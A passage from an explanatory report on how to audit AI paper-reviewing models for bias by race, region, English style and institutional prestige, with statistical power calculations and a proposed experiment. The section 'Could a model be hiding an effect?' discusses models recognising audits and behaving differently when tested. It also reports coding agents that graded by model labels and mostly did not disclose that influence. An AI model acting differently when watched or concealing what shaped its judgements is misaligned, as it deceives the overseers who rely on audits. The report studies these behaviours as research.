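None of the differences between native-like and non-native-like English was significant, and the average scores were almost identical. GPT-5.5's decisions came closest to showing a penalty for non-native-like English. It accepted only the native-like version of 6.2% of papers (about 31) and only the non-native-like version of 3.0% (about 15). Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence of a penalty because only one of the six models showed such a split.

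When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, all three significantly favoured the native-like versions, GPT-5.5 by nearly seven to one. So these models could detect the difference, but they seem to give it little weight by default.

However, the test was mild, because the rewrites contained no grammatical errors and left most sentences unchanged. A standard measure of vocabulary range was 63.9 for the native-like versions, 58.0 for the non-native-like ones and 60.8 for the originals. A paper by someone who struggles with English may differ much more from a native speaker's. The native-like versions also contained more hedges, words such as "may" and "appears" that soften a claim, and the models penalised heavy hedging. This could have hidden a small preference for native-like vocabulary.

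Confident wording had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. The cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so the effect on ordinary papers is probably smaller. It could still lead to regional bias if authors in some countries hedge more. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that native and non-native writers express certainty differently, but they didn't compare the scores of real authors from different countries.

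Other evidence suggests that style has some influence. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that, in many fields, ChatGPT gave higher scores to REF articles whose abstracts used more complex language, while expert scores were mostly unrelated to this complexity. This pattern would disadvantage authors who write simple sentences because English is their second language. But the abstracts also differed in content, which the rewriting experiment held nearly constant.

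### Recognising the author from the text

A model may also be able to identify a paper's authors when their names are removed. When Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini their ten *PNAS* papers without names, it correctly identified who wrote six of them. It had no internet access and its training data ended before the published versions appeared, but it had learned the titles and authors from preprints, working papers and media coverage. Before the audit, the researchers checked that the model could no longer identify any authors from the altered versions.

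Ten recent papers from a famous journal are a small and unusual sample, but a model's memory of its training data is a wider problem for research assessment. Most of Thelwall and Kurt's articles were at least five years old when GPT-4o-mini scored them. Its training data may have included some of them with the authors' names attached, so leaving out the names doesn't guarantee that the model scored the articles blind.

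Even a new paper's topic and approach may reveal its author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training, each with a list of five possible authors. When the other four worked in the same area, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on a small set of papers, which is below chance and therefore a poor baseline.

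The result also depends on who else is on the list. The researchers also tested candidates from another database, chosen from research areas closer to the true author's. They kept the smallest group of names to which the model gave at least half of the total probability. This group averaged 2.78 of the five names and included the true author about 51% of the time. Picking that many names at random would include the author 56% of the time (2.78 / 5). The model could apparently identify the research area but not the individual. This could still help a reviewer who already suspects a few people from different areas.

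### Models know some regions' scientists better

Recognition matters more for fairness because it is not equally likely for everyone. Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, gave three models the names of 100,000 physicists, asked for a profile of each and checked the answers. The table shows the estimated chance that a model recognised a physicist, adjusted for citations, publications and career stage. The last column gives the chance that a physicist has a Wikipedia page.

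| Region | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Western Europe | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Oceania | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Latin America | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Africa | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Asia | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Claude was about four times as likely to recognise a physicist in North America as one in Asia with a similar record. Liu and colleagues argue that models amplify existing inequalities, but by this comparison only Claude was clearly more unequal than Wikipedia. The prompt gave only a name, and many Chinese and Korean researchers share their full name with other scientists, so some of the Asian disadvantage may come from ambiguous names rather than missing knowledge.

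The models' training data is part of the cause. Liu and colleagues found 53 physicists whose Wikipedia pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Having a page raised their chance of being recognized by an estimated 27 percentage points compared with similar physicists.

*Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) tested memory differently, by asking three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 researchers from eight regions and measuring the share of real co-authors that each model reproduced. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for less cited ones. Kalhor and Mashhadi describe the results for parts of Africa as more balanced, meaning that the gap between highly cited and less cited researchers was smaller there. That could happen if a model reproduced few co-authors for either group, so it doesn't mean that models do as well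 on African researchers as on American ones.

Their matching rule was also loose. It compared only surnames and accepted any pair with a similarity above 0.6, so Wang matches Yang, which differs by one letter in four. A model that guessed common Chinese surnames would get credit for co-authors it didn't know. With a threshold of 0.9, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10.

None of these studies tested whether a model gives higher scores to authors it recognises. A simple calculation gives a sense of how much that could matter. If recognition adds b points to a score, and the chance of recognition is r₁ in one region and r₂ in another, the average gap is b × (r₁ − r₂). With Claude's figures for North America and Asia and a bonus of one point on a ten-point scale, that is

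1 × (0.033 − 0.008) = 0.025 points

The average effect would be tiny because models recognise few people, and it would be almost entirely among famous scientists, whom models recognise far more often. Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognised 71% of the men and 57% of the women.

### Blinding as a remedy

Software can delete the author line, which prevents the model from reacting to the name or university printed there. This is a stronger remedy than an instruction to be fair, which leaves the information in the prompt. Deletion takes almost no effort and removes the direct effects of apparent race, country and prestige together, so an editor doesn't need to know which of them the model responds to.

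Hiding author names can't remove the country differences that Thelwall and Kurt found, because those differences appeared without an author line. It also can't remove what a model has memorized about a preprint. Similarly, NIH's human reviewers could still identify some applicants when names were hidden.

A model with web access may also find the author's name through a search. The AAAI-26 system read anonymous papers, but Biswas and colleagues report that it could search the web when it assessed a paper's significance. Its instructions restricted the review's references to published work at relevant venues, but a search on the paper's topic could still return the authors' own named preprint. An editor can prevent this by turning off web search, although that makes it harder for the system to check whether the work is new.

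Editors could also follow Howell and colleagues and ask the model who wrote a paper before using its review. If it answers correctly, the blinding has failed. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may still have inferred the author's country. Rewriting the whole paper to hide its origin is riskier, since it can alter the score by changing the tone and can introduce mistakes that change the scientific content.

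### What deployed systems disclose

No deployed AI review system appears to have published its results by the author's race or country. The closest is AAAI-26, whose organisers analysed 5,834 survey responses. Biswas and colleagues compare the answers by role (author, reviewer or senior committee member) and by whether an author's paper was accepted. The survey measures satisfaction among people who chose to reply, so even a breakdown by country would not show whether the reviews were fair.

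The AAAI-26 reviews contained no scores, which makes a comparison harder. The organisers could still count the serious weaknesses that the AI review and the human reviews listed for each paper, then test whether the difference varied with the country of the authors' institutions. As in the gender study, comparing two judgements of the same paper would largely control for differences in quality. Conferences usually collect affiliations at submission, so the organisers could run this test for country without using names. For race, they would need to ask the authors or infer it from names and accept some errors.

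## Why race and region are harder to test than gender or prestige

Most audits of reviewing models find that the models slightly favour well-known universities. The evidence on race and region is less firm. Those effects may be smaller, but experimenters also have worse tools for measuring them.

| Attribute | Signal on the title page | How clear it is | What else it suggests | Categories needed |
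|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | First name | Clear for most English names, unclear for many romanised Chinese names | Age, sometimes origin | Usually two, which leaves out non-binary authors |
| Prestige | University | Clear for famous universities, less so for obscure ones | Country, funding, sometimes the race of the students | Two or more levels on one scale |
| Race | First name and surname | Clear for names chosen for the purpose, unclear for many real authors | Class, nationality, migration, religion, age | Four or five in the United States, no agreed number for the world |
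| Region | Country of the university | Usually explicit | Prestige, wealth, language, likely ethnicity | Two blocs, or nearly 200 countries |

An experimenter can change an author's gender or university without changing much else. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of models that make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, gives men and women of each race the same surnames, so Emily Walsh differs from Greg Walsh only in the first name. Howell and colleagues paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away.

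Race and region don't allow such a close comparison. Changing Greg Walsh to Jamal Washington changes the surname as well as the first name. Changing an author's affiliation from Harvard to the University of Lagos changes the country, but also the institution's wealth and rank.

### Racial categories are national

An American audit could code both Darius Mosby and Musa Adebayo as Black, although Darius Mosby suggests an African American and Musa Adebayo suggests a Nigerian, perhaps a Muslim, from his country's racial majority. A model could treat the two quite differently, and an average over both would not show how it treats either one. Howell's eight Black names, such as Keisha Towns and Darnell Dawkins, are all African American, so the results may not hold for authors from Africa. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Nigerian, Ethiopian and Zimbabwean names, but only with universities in those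 countries.

American categories also miss distinctions that matter elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues note that South Indian names often indicate caste, that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and that some Chinese people adopt a Western name for professional use. Howell's list includes George Yang as an Asian American name, but it could just as well belong to a researcher in Shanghai.

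An author's affiliation can change what their name suggests. Musa Adebayo looks like a local researcher at the University of Lagos and a migrant at a German university. In Chicago, he could be a migrant or an American with Nigerian parents. If a model scores a paper from Chicago lower under his name than under the name Katie Burns, the cause could be race, nationality, religion or migration.

Morla and colleagues measured some of these extra associations by asking ten volunteers what 30 names suggested to them. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also associated 56% of the Black names, but none of the white ones, with lower socio-economic status, and thought 95% of the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. The team therefore doesn't interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race.

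When the team put similar questions to four language models, the answers about class varied widely. One model classified 93% of the Black names as lower in status, while a Qwen model classified none that way. The same names can therefore carry a strong class signal for one model and no detectable one for another.

A name's age and familiarity matter too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six locally run models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred older, more popular and white names, and names that were less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. Filling a blank is very different from reviewing a paper, but age and popularity may affect reviews as well. Morla's volunteers rated Black names less familiar than white ones (3.01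 against 3.95 on a five-point scale), so a model that merely prefers common names could appear to be racially biased.

Names can be unclear about gender too. Many Chinese names indicate gender only through their characters, which are lost in Latin script. Macharla Vasu's team used Yichen Li as a man's name, but there are also women called Yichen. The gender of some European names depends on the country. Gautam and colleagues mention Andrea and Nicola, which Italians tend to give to boys and Germans to girls. Unclear names dilute a gender gap, just as wrong labels shrink a racial one. But an experimenter can drop them and still have plenty of ordinary names for men and women from most countries. In an audit of race, dropping unclear names leaves the names with the strongest stereotypes.

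### Few famous universities are in poor countries

An affiliation usually states the country, but the country's name can be ambiguous. AlDahoul and colleagues included requests from the country of Georgia in the experiment where models chose who should receive an article. In 39% of its explanations for those requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that Georgia could also mean the American state. In 40% of the cases where Gemma 3n E2B chose the Georgian, it gave closeness to the university as a reason, so it probably assumed the person was American.

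Grouping countries is less certain. The published list that AlDahoul's team used puts Bulgaria, Croatia, Romania and Taiwan in the Global South, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude all put them in the Global North.

The larger problem is rank. Let ρ be the correlation between region and prestige across the universities in an experiment. When a regression estimates both effects together, the variance of each estimate is

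1 / (1 − ρ²)

times what it would be if region and prestige were unrelated. In the economics audit described earlier, which had no famous department outside the United States and Britain and no lesser-known one inside them, ρ was 1 and no amount of data could separate the two effects.

Macharla Vasu's design is much better. None of its eight higher-ranked institutions is in Vietnam or Africa, compared with four of the eight lower-ranked ones. The correlation between rank and location in those places is therefore 0.58 in absolute value, which increases the variance of the estimates by a factor of only 1.5. But all the information about those poorer countries comes from lower-ranked universities. A regression can still give an estimate for a top university in Ethiopia, but only by assuming that a change of country has the same effect at every rank. Researchers can't test that assumption with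 real universities, because none in Ethiopia has the standing of MIT.

Matching universities by research output helps, but the matched universities can still differ in national standing. The University of Lagos is one of the leading universities in Nigeria, while an American university with similar output would be ordinary by American standards. A model could respond to world standing or to national standing, and an experimenter cannot match the two universities on both.

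### More runs don't replace more names

Howell and colleagues collected 80,000 responses for each task with a named author. This sounds like more than enough to detect even a tiny racial gap, but they came from eight names in each of the main groups and from ten papers. Suppose an experiment has K names per group and P papers, and the model scores each combination R times. The variance of the estimated gap between two groups is then about

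2 × V_name / K + V_paper / P + 2 × V_run / (K × P × R)

V_name is the variance between the average scores of names in the same group. V_paper measures how much the gap between the groups changes from one paper to another. V_run is the variance between repeated scores for the same paper under the same name. V_run can be large. Morla's team found that a Claude Haiku model gave a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical requests.

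Repeats appear only in the last term. With enough of them that term vanishes, but the other two stay exactly as they were.

Take a 100-point scale with invented but plausible values. Names in the same group have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, about the most that Howell's standard errors for the reviewer's score allow. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between papers, and repeated scores have one of 4 points. With eight names per group, ten papers and 200 repeats (50 runs at each of four universities), the variance is

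2 × 0.0625 / 8 + 0.25 / 10 + 2 × 16 / 16,000 = 0.0156 + 0.0250 + 0.0020 = 0.0426

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.21 points. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or about 2.8 from zero, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a significant effect. The smallest gap this design can reliably detect is therefore 0.58 points. With so few names and papers, the true figure would be slightly higher.

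| Names per group | Papers | Repeats | Responses per group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 80 | 1.86 points |
| 8 | 10 | 200 | 16,000 | 0.58 points |
| 8 | 10 | 20,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.56 points |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 16,000 | 0.49 points |
| 8 | 100 | 20 | 16,000 | 0.40 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4 | 16,000 | 0.24 points |

Running a hundred times as many repeats shrinks the smallest detectable gap by only 0.02 points, while using the original 16,000 responses to cover more names and more papers cuts it by more than half.

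Howell's published standard errors account for differences between names but not for how the gap varies from paper to paper, because they were calculated as if the ten papers were the only ones of interest. For those papers, the standard error for Black authors was 0.16% of the reviewer's score and 0.37 percentage points for recommended rejections. Multiplying by 2.8 gives the smallest detectable effects, about 0.3 points for the score and 1 percentage point for rejections. Both minimums would be larger for papers in general.

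The same question arises for the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, who calculated uncertainty by resampling job postings, not names. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gave a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. Their name lists have roughly 38 first names per race. If callback rates varied between names of the same race with a standard deviation of just one point, the names alone would add a standard error of √(2/38) = 0.23 points. The 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but some of the gaps below one point in later models might not be.

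Names may matter less than this in the newest models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job, loan and triage applications. They estimated that names within a group differed by a standard deviation of only 0.004 on a standardised scale. If reviewing models behave like this, an experiment would be limited mainly by its number of papers. But the estimate rests on only five names for each combination of race and gender, so an experimenter should check it in a pilot first.

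The formula applies to universities too. Howell used two at each level of prestige, so the result is precise for those four universities but much less precise for prestige in general. An experimenter can easily fix this by sampling from both ends of rankings that list hundreds of universities. It is much harder to find 40 names that signal one race and differ in nothing else.

### Merging groups and splitting them

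Experimenters with few names sometimes merge groups to gain precision. Howell's single estimate for Asian authors, for example, is an average weighted by the number of names in each group:

merged effect = (8 × Asian American effect + 4 × Chinese effect + 4 × Indian effect) / 16

If the model took 0.4 points off for Chinese names and treated the others like white names, the average effect across the merged groups would be only 0.1 points. Howell's team merged the groups after seeing little variation between them, but a sizeable difference could go undetected in groups this small. With the invented values above, an experiment comparing four Chinese names with four Indian names could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.69 points.

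Averaging results across models causes the same problem. In Gao's experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01. The average is a 0.4-point gap in favour of Black names, which hides the larger gaps in opposite directions.

Keeping the groups separate also requires more comparisons, because g groups form g(g − 1)/2 pairs. Two genders give one comparison, six racial or national groups give 15, and ten countries give 45. Without correction, 15 independent tests of an unbiased model would have a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level among the 15 tests keeps that chance below 5%, but it raises the smallest detectable gap from 2.8 to about 3.8 standard errors, or from 0.58 to 0.78 points in the example.

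Some audits report the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups instead of comparing groups in pairs. Morla and colleagues prove that this difference grows with the number of groups even if the model is perfectly fair. The expected range of six random draws is 2.25 times the expected difference between two. In their first draft, they compared a six-group range with the difference between two repeated runs and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias, when almost all of it came from having six groups.

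### Could a model be hiding an effect?

A model may detect that it is being audited and answer more carefully than it normally would. Post-training may also have taught it to avoid racial bias wherever race is obvious, whether or not it detects a test. Either effect could make the model appear less racially biased in an audit than it is in ordinary use, and neither necessarily applies to prestige.

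The strongest sign of such a difference comes from charitable aid. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models divide $10,000 among people who asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. In the transparent version, the requests in a prompt were identical apart from the names. In the disguised version, the circumstances differed too, and Lukk balanced names and circumstances across many prompts so that no single prompt looked like an audit. The gap between racial groups was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one.

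Identical requests call for identical sums, which partly explains why a model would split the money evenly, even without detecting a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by having models rank four job, loan or triage applications, with ties allowed. The models tied every set of applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, and every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. An even split in a transparent test is therefore no evidence that a model is suppressing a racial preference.

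Their disguised test is more informative, and it found no hidden penalty in hiring. On average, Black applicants ranked within 0.01 positions of white applicants (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.06). The lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one Lukk found in rankings.

In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what each request was for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the transparent comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single applications. Audits of paper reviewing normally show a model one paper under one name, so most current models probably don't recognize these audits as bias tests from the format alone.

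A model's reports may be incomplete, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier, trained on six models' internal activations, that could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but the experiment doesn't establish that this changes how they judge people.

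The evidence about training is older and mixed. Lukk cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models expressed positive attitudes to African Americans when asked directly but associated speakers of their dialect with very negative traits. Post-training appeared to widen this difference. By contrast, when Karvonen and Marks made hiring prompts more realistic in 2025, the gaps that emerged favoured Black candidates. An experimenter who suspects a hidden effect therefore can't assume that it disadvantages the group being studied.

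Howell and colleagues argue that post-training has reduced demographic bias but has not targeted institutional status, which would help explain why prestige effects are easier to find. An experiment with recent coding agents fits this view. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked agents to grade answers that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher grades to answers attributed to a more capable model, and the agents mostly did not disclose the labels' influence. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. This is only indirect evidence about academic prestige, because the labels named AI systems rather than universities.

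### A better experiment

In Macharla Vasu's affiliation experiment, the authors' names always matched the country of the university. A fairer test would cross them, so that names from each origin appear at universities in each country. The invented scores below show what this adds:

| | University in Nigeria | University in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian name | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| White American name | 71.6 | 71.8 |

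An experiment with matching names would see only the 71.4 and the 71.8, a gap of 0.4 points with no way to divide it. All four cells together give

effect of country = (71.5 + 71.8) / 2 − (71.4 + 71.6) / 2 = 0.15

effect of name = (71.6 + 71.8) / 2 − (71.4 + 71.5) / 2 = 0.25

effect of a match = (71.4 + 71.8) / 2 − (71.5 + 71.6) / 2 = 0.05

The last figure would be positive if the model marked down authors who appear to be migrants.

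A full test might use five name origins (African American, white American, Nigerian, Indian and Chinese) and universities in four countries (the United States, Nigeria, India and China). Comparing African American with white American names at American universities would be the usual test of race. Comparing Nigerian with African American names at the same universities would show whether the model treats these two groups, both of which Americans would call Black, the same way.

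Within each country, the experimenter would choose several universities with high research output and several with low output to measure the effect of prestige separately from that of country. Universities at the same level in different countries should produce similar amounts of research, with similar citation rates, in the paper's field. The high level can then be no higher than Nigeria's best universities reach, which would exclude Harvard and Tsinghua from this part of the experiment.

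Each origin needs about 40 names, which is feasible. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) audited 19 models with 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups. It started from the most common names in each group and kept those that a text embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers, placed closest to that group and furthest from the others.

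Choosing names only for distinctiveness might favour those with strong stereotypes, so an experimenter auditing models' reviews should also ask each model, in a separate session, what origin, class, age and religion it associates with each name. The experimenter would exclude names that a model misreads from the analysis for that model. The remaining names should have similar ratings for class, age and familiarity as far as possible.

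The test should include many papers that the model nearly accepts or nearly rejects. If scores follow a bell curve and the acceptance threshold is fixed, a small shift in score changes the most decisions when the model rejects half the papers. At Howell's rejection rate of about 7%, the same shift changes only a third as many. The experimenter could find borderline papers by having each model review anonymous versions several times. Some stronger and weaker papers should stay in so that the result also covers ordinary submissions. The model should also choose between two different borderline papers, with the author lines swapped in half the runs, because a small preference may appear only when places are limited.

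With 200 papers, the design has

5 name origins × 4 countries × 2 levels of output × 200 papers × 5 repeats = 40,000 responses per model

for the scores, half of what Howell collected for a single task. Each origin gets 8,000 of them. With the same invented variances as before, the smallest detectable gap between two name origins is 0.26 points, or about 0.33 after correction for all ten pairs of origins. Running it on five current models would take 200,000 responses, and the results for each model should appear separately.

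Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in some of their triage rankings to test whether their analysis would recover them. It recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimates for gaps of 0.10 and below were too uncertain to exclude zero. An audit that reports no bias is much more convincing if it includes a test like this.

The other safeguard is to check that every group of names appears on equally good papers. In one side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker job applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for white names. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points, which disappeared when they compared Black and white names on the same applications.

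### What it still couldn't separate

Even this experiment could not isolate race. A model can rate an African American name and a white American name the same on class and familiarity but still associate them with different things that nobody thought to ask about. Testing with names also leaves out the many Black American authors whose names give no hint of their race.

The effects of migration and nationality would still be partly confounded. The calculation above assumes that a mismatch between name and country means the same thing in both directions. But a Nigerian name at an American university is unremarkable, while an American name at a small Nigerian university may suggest a visiting scholar, a missionary or a mistake in the author line. The model's reaction to this unusual combination would distort the estimated effects of both name and country.

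The effect of region would still be mixed with the effect of national standing, for the reason given for Lagos. The experiment also couldn't show how a model would treat a Nigerian university as famous as Harvard, because no such university exists.

Most real papers have several authors, often from different countries. The audits by Howell's and Macharla Vasu's teams both used a single author, so it is unknown whether a model responds to the first author, the last, the most famous or the mixture. Testing this would multiply the number of author lines again. A paper with a Nigerian first author and a German senior author may get a different score from the same paper with the order reversed, and the design above has no obvious place for either version.
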